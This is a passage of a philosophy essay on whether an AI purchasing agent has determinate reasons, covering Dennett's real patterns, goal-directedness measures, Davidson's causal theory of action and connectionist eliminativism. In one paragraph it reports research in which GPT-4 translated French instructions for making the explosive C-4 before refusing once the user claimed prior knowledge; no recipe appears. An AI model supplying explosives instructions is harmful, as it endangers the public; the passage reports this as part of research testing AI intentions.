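He suggests two ways the order in people's reasons might arise like this. The first is selection, whether by evolution or learning, which may lead a system to follow a wise rule that it does not store anywhere. The shape of a bird's wing, for example, fits the principles of aerodynamics, although the bird contains no statement of them. The second is language. An inner state may vary in many dimensions at once, but a speaker has to express it in one of a limited number of sentences, which are more definite than the state itself.

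Both suggestions apply to a language model, since training selects for good predictions and the output consists of separate tokens. Suppose that after "because it was", the model gives "cheaper" a probability of 0.55 and "cleaner" 0.45. If the software always selects the most probable token, the agent will say "cheaper" every time a manager asks in the same way, even though the two words were almost equally probable.

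This argument removes a natural objection to interpretivism, that an orderly pattern of reasons must be an illusion if engineers find no matching order inside the system. But it shows only that an orderly pattern can arise without an orderly mechanism. Some do come from orderly mechanisms, as in the first set of frames, and Dennett's claim is that Fodor's view goes beyond the evidence, not that it is wrong. If definite words can come from an indefinite process, then the agent's explanation "because it was cheaper" is weak evidence that price mattered much more than emissions.

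### From Fodor to Churchland

Dennett places five philosophers on a scale from the most to the least realist about beliefs. All of them accept that folk psychology lets us predict people well, but they disagree about why.

Fodor is at one end, with what Dennett calls industrial-strength realism, on which beliefs are things in the head like cells or viruses. Davidson comes next. He thinks beliefs are real but does not look for them among the parts of the brain. He compares two interpretations that fit a person equally well to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett calls his own position mild realism. He agrees with Davidson that when we talk about beliefs, we indirectly measure dispositions spread through the brain and body. But he thinks two good interpretations might conflict outright, even about whether a person will kill herself,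 with no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

The American pragmatist Richard Rorty departs from Dennett in the other direction, holding that the patterns exist only for the people who see them. Dennett objects that this leaves no difference between folk psychology and astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in human affairs, and people have become rich by selling those patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on them. The objection seems right, because a manager who relies on the agent's apparent thrift when budgeting will lose money if the thrift isn't real.

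Paul Churchland, at the far end of the range of views, expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than folk psychology that we will conclude there never were any beliefs. Dennett replies that a more accurate theory may be too cumbersome to replace a handy one. Neural networks provide limited support for this reply. Engineers can list every weight and activation, but people still predict a network's behavior by talking about what it is trying to do. The support is limited because such a list is not the better theory Churchland was hoping for.

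Dennett answers the question of whether beliefs exist by comparing them to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is an abstract point, and so is the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. He thinks the center of gravity deserves to be called real because it helps us describe real forces, while the sock point has no use. He declines to say whether this makes him a realist or an instrumentalist, because he thinks the view is clearer than either label.

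### Too many patterns

Under the compression test, a pattern is real if it shortens the description of the data at all. An agent's purchasing record could contain many such patterns, including some that nobody would call reasons, such as a tendency to choose suppliers with short names.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that we cannot rule out any pattern as nonreal. We can write any set of measurements as the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder, and scientists do this routinely. In data on the height of the sea surface, oceanographers find a bulge of about twenty kilometers at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find hills and valleys of up to 150 meters, which they attribute to uneven gravity, and much smaller differences due to tides, winds and currents. Researchers studying one of these patterns can treat the others as noise.

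McAllister then asks what could distinguish patterns that correspond to something in the world from those that do not. He argues that compression can't. If a real structure causes one pattern in a data set and a second pattern has no cause, we could change the other influences on the data so that the second pattern compresses them better than the first, even though the real structure still affects the data. Prediction can't distinguish them either, because a pattern that fits new data badly is still present in them, only with more noise, and any limit on the permitted noise would be arbitrary. He concludes that all patterns are real and that each is the trace of some combination of causes.

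This criticism of Dennett is hasty. We can subtract an arbitrary pattern from a data set, but the remainder will usually take as many bits to describe as the original did, and we must also describe the pattern. Such a pattern fails the test because it does not shorten the description, and requiring a shorter description is not an arbitrary limit. McAllister's claim that compression does not reveal causes is stronger. Frame F shows this, since it has the same origin as the other frames but no discernible pattern. An interpretivist can accept this if she only wants to describe the agent's behavior, but it is a problem if she wants to know which consideration led the agent to act.

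The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to reduce the number of real patterns by excluding redundant ones, which we could ignore without losing any information. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez give a counterexample to their definition. They describe a data set made of two copies of a 600-megabyte random string. The first 200 megabytes of the string are a real pattern in the data because they occur twice. If we add 200 megabytes of unrelated noise to this pattern, the result is redundant, but it still passes Ladyman and Ross's test because it carries information about the data and is shorter than any full description of the data.

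Suñé and Martínez propose a repair. Let K(D|P) be the length of the shortest program that produces the data D when it has the pattern P as an input. A pattern Q is dispensable if some simpler pattern P satisfies

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P),

which means that Q adds nothing to what P already tells us about the data. This removes the piece with the added noise. They acknowledge that one can still make any random string a real pattern by writing it down twice and calling the result a data set, so the data have to come from the world.

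Their repair gives an odd result in the supplier case if, over a long record, the agent always bought from the supplier that was both cheapest and cleanest. Once we have the list of offers and know that it always bought the cheapest boxes, learning that they were also the cleanest adds nothing to what we know about its orders. The same holds if we start from cleanliness and then learn about price. The repair therefore treats whichever description takes longer to state as dispensable, and keeps both if they are equally long, even though length is a poor guide to what the agent cares about.

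In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen (2024) thinks that the definition of a pattern was never meant to determine by itself which particular examples count, so critics who invent perverse patterns expect the wrong thing from it. This is a fair defense of the general notion of a pattern, but it also means that finding the agent's reason requires more than that notion.

### What the observer contributes

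By the compression test, a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, though which patterns we notice and use depends on us. If we rewrote a noisy frame as a string of digits in base sixteen, no human would notice the bars, but the short description would still exist. Dennett says that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that we miss, and that these patterns would be there all along.

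The length of a description also depends on the programming language used to write it. Suñé and Martínez explain that changing the language alters all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a large data set. But it could matter for a short record of purchases, where using the pattern might save only a few bits.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, reinterprets Dennett's idea as an account of how minds come to see the world as they do. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for every string, so the brain cannot be using that quantity. He replaces it with the total description length of a model M of data D:

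TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D|M),

where the first term is the length of the model and the second is the cost of correcting its errors. He illustrates this with the string 0110111001101110, and for simplicity charges one bit per error. A model that repeats "01" eight times costs 2 bits plus 10 for errors, or 12 in total. One that repeats "01101111" twice costs 8 plus 2, or 10, and copying out the whole string costs 16. He prefers the second of these, although a model he doesn't consider, "01101110" repeated twice, makes no errors and costs only 8.

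On Gładziejewski's account, the brain does something similar when it predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model. Tables, tigers and selves are the patterns it extracts this way. He calls the view Kantian because it takes our everyday picture of the world to represent a structure in sensory data. This plausibly explains why people so naturally see desires in a purchasing agent. But the sensory data are the manager's, and the same process would lead her to see desires in a cartoon. To find out whether the agent has desires, we have to ask how much of the pattern comes from her interpretation.

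Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher of science, has proposed a criterion for when a pattern is real. The Santa Fe Institute sums it up this way: the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. More formally, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's states into those that the pattern describes. One of his examples is a stunt in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and obtained a signal that seemed to correlate with thinking about other people's perspectives.

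The chess player in the Game of Life passes this test if a compact set of rules can translate streams of gliders into moves. A rock fails because, although we could match the changing states of its atoms with the moves of a famous game, we would have to list the matches one by one, and the list would contain the whole game. Dennett's own criterion is less clear about such cases because he says little about the complexity of an interpretation scheme, so Millhouse's is better here. A pattern can meet Millhouse's criterion to a greater or lesser degree, but he does not conclude that imperfect descriptions are fictions. In *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona College of Information Science interview about a new book on Dennett's idea, he says that information theory can help explain how we can learn about reality from idealized models.

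However, Millhouse's test does not settle whether the agent's goal concerns price or emissions if we apply it to the agent's orders. The orders are already in plain English, and it is equally easy to read either goal into them. The test might favor one goal if we applied it to the network's activations, since one translation could turn out to be much simpler. But an interpretivist who relied on that result would no longer be neutral about inner workings.

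### Measuring goal-directedness

Computer scientists have turned the intentional stance into computable measures. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description states what the system does in response to each input. An agent description states a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do what best achieves it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a clearer case, because a device description would have to list a huge number of weights, while the agent description "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

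Their experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with four colored balloons. As a device, the triangle responds to its last move and to what is in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴ different devices, or over 10¹⁴. As an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons. It takes 48 bits to single out one of the devices and only 2 to single out one of the goals. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

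P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed behavior, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions. If M_g is nine times as large as M_d, the probability that the triangle is an agent is 0.9. Orseau and colleagues found that some movements came out as those of an agent and others as those of a device. An object that switched goals could still count as an agent, provided it did so rarely. They call the probability subjective, since it depends on which descriptions the observer considers and how likely she finds them beforehand.

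MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a simpler alternative to the agent, which is pure chance. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. To measure how well the goal of getting cheese predicts this, they consider mice at every level of success, from always running away from the cheese to always reaching it, and assume that each is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. They pick the one that best predicts the real mouse and compare it with a coin toss. For a single choice among n options, the measure is

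MEG = max E[log π(D|S) − log(1/n)],

where π(D|S) is the probability that the model mouse makes choice D in situation S. With natural logarithms, the best model scores −0.50 and the coin toss −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A perfect mouse gets 0.69.

This is the compression test in another form. With the same logarithm, bar code also saves 0.19 per dot when 20 percent of the dots are wrong. As it should, the score stays the same if the value of cheese doubles, and it is zero for a system that cannot affect the cheese. More surprisingly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. Because the measure compares predictions with chance, a high score shows only that the behavior is predictable given some goal. A description of the system as a plain device might predict the behavior equally well. If we allowed goals such as "do whatever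 this system does", every perfectly predictable system would get the top score.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and finds related problems with attempts to detect goals inside a network. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations of interacting agents. This conclusion is stronger than it needs to be, because the score can be calculated once an observer has chosen the data, the candidate goals and the alternative to compare them with. But different choices can give different scores.

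The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose may not single out one goal. Suppose a purchasing agent always chooses among ten suppliers, and the one it picks is always both the cheapest and the cleanest. Saving money and cutting emissions then both get the highest possible score, log 10 or about 2.30. The two scores can differ only if the observer includes cases in which one supplier is cheaper and another is cleaner.

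## What makes one reason the reason for which an agent acted

Suppose the purchasing agent has both reasons to order from X, the lower price and the lower emissions, and the manager wants to know which one it acted on. In an essay first published in 1963 and collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) argues that the reason for which someone acts is the one that caused the action. This became the standard view in the philosophy of action, but it fits awkwardly with interpretivism, which Davidson also accepted.

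### Davidson's argument

Davidson's "primary reason" for an action pairs a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind with a belief that this action is of that kind. The favorable attitude need not be a considered judgment, since a man may have a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. For the purchasing agent, one such pair is a desire to save money and a belief that ordering from X will save it.

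A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions of it. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a prowler without knowing it. He performs a single action, but his desire for light is his reason for flipping the switch and not for alerting the prowler.

The argument that reasons are causes has four steps:

1. An agent can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason.
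2. Something must therefore distinguish the reason it acted on from any others it had.
3. The best account of the difference is that the reason it acted on caused the action and the others did not.
4. So the reason for which an agent acts is a cause of its action.

For Davidson, causation distinguishes "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight" from "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight". In another example, someone who poisons a man named Charles has two motives, to spare Charles suffering and to be rid of him, and can be mistaken about which of them led to the poisoning.

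The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a good rival account would undermine it. Speaks (2004) notes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson's main support for the causal claim is that he sees no real alternative. Davidson did consider the view that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. For example, a driver's arm movement makes sense once we learn that he raised his arm to signal a turn. Davidson replied that the driver may have been approaching a turn, known that he should signal and known how, and still have raised his arm for some other reason. The pattern includes both the reason and the action without explaining how they are connected.

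### Why interpretivists have a problem

An interpreter ascribes the attitudes that best make sense of what the agent does. Both of the agent's reasons make sense of the order for X. The principle of charity does not favor either, because it is no more rational to buy boxes for their low price than for their low emissions. The interpreter can conclude that the agent had both reasons, but Davidson's argument seems to require a further fact about which one the agent acted on.

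According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, two leading motifs of Davidson's mature philosophy are that no strict laws govern mental phenomena and that explaining an action by its reasons is a form of causal explanation. These claims seem to conflict, since Davidson also held that a strict law covers every case of cause and effect. He thought they were compatible because, in his view, events cause one another however we describe them, but a law applies to events only under certain descriptions.

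Davidson gives the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, if the agent's coming to believe that X is cheaper caused its order, some strict law covers the two events, probably under a description of electrical changes in chips, but there need be no strict law about beliefs and orders. We describe the events in mental terms by interpreting the agent, and causation holds between the events however we describe them.

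This makes the two views consistent, but it does not show that the causal view helps an interpreter. In *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, Kietzmann (2022) points out that Davidson's radical interpreter never investigates causes. She looks for the most coherent account of the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings, and Davidson adds that the most plausible reason was the cause only after she has settled on it. In *A cause for concern*, Hutto (1999) likewise objects that the causal claim does not help explain how we determine for which reasons we act.

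### Finding the reason in a wider pattern

Opponents of Davidson have tried to identify the reason an agent acted on without mentioning causes. One proposal, which Kietzmann draws from the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, is that the reason for which someone acts is the one that is part of their practical knowledge. This is the knowledge people normally have, without observing themselves, of what they are doing and why.

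Self-deception is a problem for the proposal. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to Betty, who is in financial trouble, and sincerely thinks he is doing it to help a friend. His real motive is to appear generous, but he cannot admit this to himself. Davidson could say that one part of Adrian's mind contains attitudes that merely justify the gift, while attitudes in another part caused it. The proposal is even less promising for the purchasing agent, because we are partly trying to find out whether its explanations express any knowledge of its reasons.

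The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had a better answer to cases like Adrian's. He held that the reason someone acted on is the one that best fits a wider story about that person's character, opinions and other actions, preferably a story the person would accept. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, finds a similar view in Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined walking along a river with his student James Taylor when Taylor suddenly stretches out his arm and pushes him into the water. Taylor might have been pointing at a church steeple, or he might have pushed Wittgenstein out of subconscious hatred. We would accept that he was pointing if the steeple was in view, he had never been unfriendly and people knew him to be truthful.

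The manager can use this method too. If the agent has usually chosen the cheaper supplier when price and emissions conflicted, the best interpretation is that it chose X for its price. But the philosopher William Child objects that a method can track a causal difference without mentioning causes. Bird-watchers distinguish a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its length and pitch, but the difference between the songs is which bird produced them. Queloz replies that this shows only that a difference in reasons could be causal, not that it must be. This reply is correct but doesn't settle the dispute.

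Von Wright's view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a thrifty agent once picks a supplier because of its low emissions, and nothing else the agent does reflects a concern for emissions. The wider story about the agent would still be that it chose the supplier for its price. Davidson can say that the story is wrong about this one order, but von Wright recognizes no further fact that could make it wrong.

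In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru accepts that Davidson's opponents have answered his challenge, but poses a new one to them. People often do what they have reason to do. This is easy to explain if reasons cause actions, but otherwise it looks like a staggering coincidence. Von Wright might answer that we ascribe reasons to fit the actions. But this would not explain why reasons we have already ascribed help us predict what someone does next.

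In Capraru's example, Amelie could travel to Chicago to see Carol or to see Steve, and she goes only to see Carol. If we took away her reason to see Carol and left everything else alone, she would stay at home. This is a useful test, but it fails if Amelie goes only to see Carol and would have gone to see Steve if Carol had been away.

### Causal explanations without inner parts

Queloz suggests a compromise. When a glass breaks because someone strikes it, we can explain this by saying that the glass was fragile. The blow is the cause, and the glass's fragility makes the blow's effect intelligible. The explanation is still causal in a wide sense, because its truth depends on the blow having caused the glass to break. Similarly, the consideration that X is cheaper need not be a cause, but the fact that the agent believes it can still causally explain the order.

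An interpretivist can accept this compromise, since it doesn't require finding a separate component inside the agent that corresponds to a belief. But it doesn't tell us which reason the agent acted for. If a drunk driver with worn brakes crashes, the drunkenness and the worn brakes are both candidates for a causal explanation in the wide sense. We would want to know whether the crash would still have happened if the driver had been sober, or if the brakes had been new.

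Dennett uses this kind of comparison in a footnote to *Real Patterns*, replying to some readers of a draft who thought he meant that beliefs have no causal powers. He says that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of the right sort has already found a causal power, which he describes as a difference in the world that makes a later difference we can test by manipulation. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign at a restaurant draws a crowd in New York and presumably a smaller one in Tokyo. What people take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's color or typography does.

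This is the interpretivist's best reply, because it gives reasons a causal role without requiring anything in particular inside the agent. An engineer could change X's price and see whether the orders change, then change the font of the price list and check that the orders stay the same. However, even if the sign generally draws crowds, it doesn't explain every visit, because someone who reads it and walks in may only want to get out of the rain.

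Causation is also not enough. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip without choosing to. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have justified it, but he did not act for that reason. The attitudes must cause the action in the right way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* reports that Davidson doubted anyone could specify that way.

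Software can go wrong like this too. For example, an instruction to save money might make the agent's input so long that a program cuts off every offer except X's. The instruction causes the order for X and would justify it, but X's low price isn't why the agent chose it. Changing X's price would expose the fault, because the agent would order from X at any price.

### A two-by-two test

One can also doubt the first step of Davidson's argument. When people say that they acted for one reason and not another, they may be sincere, but they are reporting the reasoning they were aware of, which may not be what moved them. The contrast they draw might sometimes not correspond to any real difference.

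We can use the purchasing agent to test whether there is a difference. Suppose an engineer gives it offers for cardboard boxes from twenty suppliers, in random order. In the four conditions, supplier X has both a lower price and lower emissions than the rest, only a lower price, only lower emissions, or neither advantage. When X has no advantage in price or emissions, all twenty suppliers are equal in that respect. She runs each condition 100 times, restoring the agent to the same state before each run. The table shows three sets of results she might get, with invented figures for the percentage of runs in which the agent orders from X.

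| Result | Both advantages | Price only | Emissions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price is the reason | 97 | 95 | 8 | 5 |
| Both contribute | 97 | 55 | 52 | 5 |
| Either suffices | 97 | 95 | 94 | 5 |

When X has neither advantage, an agent that picks at random will choose it 5 percent of the time. In the top row, removing the price advantage lowers the rate from 97 to 8 percent, while removing the emissions advantage lowers it only to 95. With 100 runs in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of two or three points, but not one of 89. The agent has two reasons to choose X, but only price makes a clear difference to what it does. This is the kind of case Davidson had in mind, and his contrast between having a reason and acting for that reason marks a real difference here.

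In the middle row, removing either advantage lowers the rate by more than 40 points. To see how the advantages combine, we can look at the odds, which are the chance that the agent orders from X divided by the chance that it does not. The odds are 5/95 with neither advantage and 55/45 with price alone, so the price advantage multiplies them by about 23. The emissions advantage multiplies them by about 21. If the two work independently, the odds with both should be

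(5/95) × 23.2 × 20.6 ≈ 25,

which is a rate of about 96 percent and close to the 97 in the table. The natural answer to the manager is that the agent ordered from X for both reasons.

In the bottom row, removing either advantage barely changes the rate, which falls sharply only if both are missing. The choice is overdetermined, meaning that either reason would have been enough on its own. Amelie's trip is overdetermined too if she would have gone to see either friend without the other. If we tested the agent by removing only one advantage at a time, we would reach the absurd conclusion that it didn't care about price or emissions.

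This result doesn't settle which reason the agent acted for. One agent could produce it by checking prices first and looking at emissions only if several suppliers are equally cheap. Another could produce it by checking emissions first. We would probably say that they chose X for different reasons. The engineer can tell them apart by making X cleaner and a rival cheaper, since only the agent that checks prices first will switch to the rival.

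But another agent could add up points for price and emissions, weighting price so heavily that a saving of one cent outweighs any difference in emissions. If prices are in whole cents, this agent and the one that checks prices first choose the same supplier from every possible list of offers, as long as they break ties in the same way. Only the adding agent considers emissions when it orders from X, but their choices don't show this difference. An interpretivist who is neutral about inner workings must ascribe the same reasons to both. Someone who thinks they acted for different reasons must trace the causes inside them.

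The interpretivist can still give the manager an informative answer: the agent chose X because it was cheaper or cleaner, and either advantage would have been enough. According to Queloz, Wittgenstein thought that two explanations citing different motives for the same action could both be correct. So the lack of a single answer to "which one?" doesn't mean the agent had no reason.

The table only gives rates, but the manager asked about one particular order. Engineers can also rerun Tuesday's order with the same random numbers and change only X's price. Even if both advantages contribute overall, 55 of every 100 sets of random numbers lead to X on price alone and 52 on emissions alone. At least 7 must therefore lead to X on either advantage alone (55 + 52 − 100), so some orders are overdetermined. In the bottom row, at least 89 of every 100 are overdetermined. But the results for single orders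 depend partly on how the software turns random numbers into words. Another program could give the same overall rates but different results for Tuesday's order.

### Defining what an agent intended

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define the intention with which an agent acts and connect it with the agent's reasons for its choice. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would find another action just as good once that action was guaranteed to have the same outcome. For example, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and his neighbor's car burns too. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to burn without it.

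One outcome may not be reason enough. A donor might give to charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, but keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. The definition therefore allows for sets of outcomes. An agent that does a intends the outcomes in a set S if, for some alternative b,

EU(a) ≤ EU(b, with the outcomes in S fixed as a would make them),

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the results weighted by their probabilities, and no smaller set passes the same test. The agent also intends each outcome within such a set. The requirement that no smaller set passes excludes side effects, such as the charity newsletter the donor will now receive. The full definition also covers cases in which an action has the intended effect only in some circumstances.

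To apply this to the supplier case, suppose that X brings a saving and lower emissions, while a rival brings neither. The table below gives each outcome one point if the agent values it.

| What the agent values | X | Rival | Rival, saving guaranteed | Rival, lower emissions guaranteed | Rival, both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the saving | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each outcome, added up | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
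| At least one of them | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that values only the saving intends only the saving, because guaranteeing it makes the rival as good as X. An agent that adds up the points intends both outcomes together, because the rival becomes as good as X only when both are guaranteed. An agent that wants at least one of the outcomes intends each separately, because guaranteeing either one makes the rival as good as X.

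The last two agents would both produce the "either suffices" result if they reliably chose the supplier with the most points, but the manager can tell them apart if the engineer guarantees one of the outcomes. In the two-by-two test, the engineer removes X's price advantage by making every supplier expensive. To guarantee the saving, she would make every supplier cheap. The agent that adds up points would still choose X for its emissions, while the agent that wants at least one benefit would no longer care which supplier it chose. Despite this difference, both agents still count as intending both outcomes.

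To apply this version of the definition, we need to know what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version, which says that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome, alone or as part of a minimal set, changes what the agent does. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every intervention and switches to an alternative as soon as it is equally good.

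The researchers used the behavioral version on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 said to get emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This is evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple.

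A third case shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, or changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Similarly, if the engineer told the purchasing agent that the company would save money whichever offer the agent chose, the agent might conclude that the company no longer cared about price. Changing the prices in the offers would be a safer test.

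The number of possible sets is another practical obstacle. Ten outcomes already give 1,023 sets, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every minimal set is infeasible in practice. They also say it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption that an agent chooses optimally using a causal model of its environment.

Even if a purchasing agent fit that assumption perfectly, the manager could not rely on the definition to learn what led it to act. The agent described earlier checks prices first and orders from X without ever looking at emissions. But it would have chosen X for its emissions if every supplier had been equally cheap, and it would have stopped preferring X only if both benefits had been guaranteed whichever supplier it chose. Under the definition, lower emissions are therefore part of what it intended. That is a reasonable description of what the agent is disposed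 to do, but a poor explanation of what led it to order from X on Tuesday.

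## The argument that distributed networks have no determinate reasons

Two purchasing agents can always order from the same suppliers although only one of them considers emissions, so any difference in their reasons has to lie inside them. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that one kind of neural network has no separate part or state for each thing it has learned, so nobody could find one belief at work in it and another idle. They were writing about people, and their argument has four steps:

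1. Folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate inner states that have content and that can cause thoughts and actions one at a time.
2. Certain neural networks contain no such states.
3. If these networks are the best models of human memory, people contain no such states either.
4. If a better theory has nothing in it that resembles the things an older theory described, those things do not exist.

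It follows that if the networks are the best models, nobody has beliefs or desires. Philosophers call this position eliminativism.

### Alice and Inspector Clouseau

Ramsey and colleagues call the claim in step 1 propositional modularity. They say that attitudes are functionally discrete, roughly meaning that a person can gain or lose a single one. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Attitudes also have content, which people use to predict one another. For example, someone who sees a dog nearby will typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. An attitude can also be active on one occasion and idle on another.

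Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant, who she believes is there. She goes to the office. According to Ramsey and colleagues, we ordinarily assume that either desire or both might have caused the trip, and that which did is an empirical question. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, although she would have gone for the e-mail if she had not wanted to talk to him. This is Davidson's contrast between having a reason and acting for it, with the further assumption that the desire that caused the trip and the one that did not are distinct states.

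Their second example is about inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

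Some critics think that this exaggerates how separate beliefs are. Egan (1995) points out in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, rejects the whole argument on such grounds, though he grants that attitudes are discrete to some degree. Ramsey and colleagues already accept that a belief may depend on a background of others, since nobody could believe that the car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing about cars. These objections don't help much with Alice, because her two desires concern different things and she could easily have had one without the other.

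### Networks A and B

Many older models of memory fit propositional modularity well. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, with links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one proposition without changing the others. If a search through the network never reaches the node for "cats have paws", that proposition played no part in the search.

To show the contrast, Ramsey and colleagues built a small neural network, Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It stores everything it learns in 73 numbers, a weight for each of its 68 connections and an adjustable constant for each of its five hidden and output units. The researchers encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the subject ("dogs" is 11000011) and eight for the predicate ("have fur" is 00001111). They then trained the network on sixteen propositions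 until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one.

| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The dashes mark combinations that were not in the training set. The researchers report the network's response to two of these. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, so it had done more than memorize a list.

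One might ask whether Network A got "Cats have legs" right because it had stored that dogs have legs or because it had stored that cats have paws. In a semantic network, we could answer this by tracing the search. But in Network A, many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each weight helps to store many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether a particular stored proposition played a causal role.

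The network's arithmetic supports them up to a point. An input of zero contributes nothing, so the network uses only 41 of its 73 numbers to process "Cats have legs", but it also uses each of those 41 for other propositions. The total input to a hidden unit is the sum of a part that depends on the subject, a part that depends on the predicate, and a constant. Therefore, no change to the weights from the input units can alter this total for "Dogs have fur" without altering it for some other proposition. The network has something like separate contributions for "cats" and for "legs", which may be why it handles new combinations well, but it has no separate contributions for whole propositions.

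Network B learned the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one new node. Ramsey and colleagues found many differences scattered throughout Networks A and B, but could not identify any of them as the new proposition. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks that start training from different weights will usually end up with different weights throughout, even if they learn exactly the same propositions.

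### What the argument is conditional on

Ramsey and colleagues stress that their thesis is conditional. They argue that if human memory works like Network A, then people don't have beliefs, but they don't try to show that it does work that way. They expect some readers to argue instead that because people obviously have beliefs, such networks cannot be good models of them.

The condition is quite demanding. The network must spread its information widely over its weights, and its hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols. The researchers must also intend it as a rival account of thinking. If they intend it as an account of how the brain carries out a process that folk psychology already describes correctly, it would not compete with folk psychology, just as a chemist's account of ink does not compete with a critic's account of a novel.

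In reply, some philosophers accept that nobody can find symbols in Network A but argue that such a network can supplement folk psychology, for instance by explaining how people recall things so quickly. This is reasonable, but it does not refute the conditional, since it denies only that the networks are rivals to folk psychology. It also leaves open whether such a supplement would contain anything that determines why Alice went to her office.

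Early critics also doubted that anyone could train a network on several thousand propositions, let alone several hundred thousand. The training of language models has since shown that this is possible. Another objection was that people learn facts one at a time, whereas Network A needs retraining for each new one. This objection is also weaker now, because a language model can use a fact in its input without any change to its weights.

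Part of the condition holds automatically for the purchasing agent, because its memory is a neural network. But its coding may be less diffuse than Network A's, and engineers can investigate whether it is. A description of its weights also may not compete with a description of its reasons.

### Do believers have anything in common?

Ramsey and colleagues add an argument about kinds. Philosophers call a description projectable if it supports general laws. "Made of copper" is projectable, because we can learn something about one copper wire by testing another, whereas testing one object in a desk drawer teaches us little about the others. In folk psychology, "believes that dogs have fur" is projectable, because we expect people who share that belief to behave alike in some ways.

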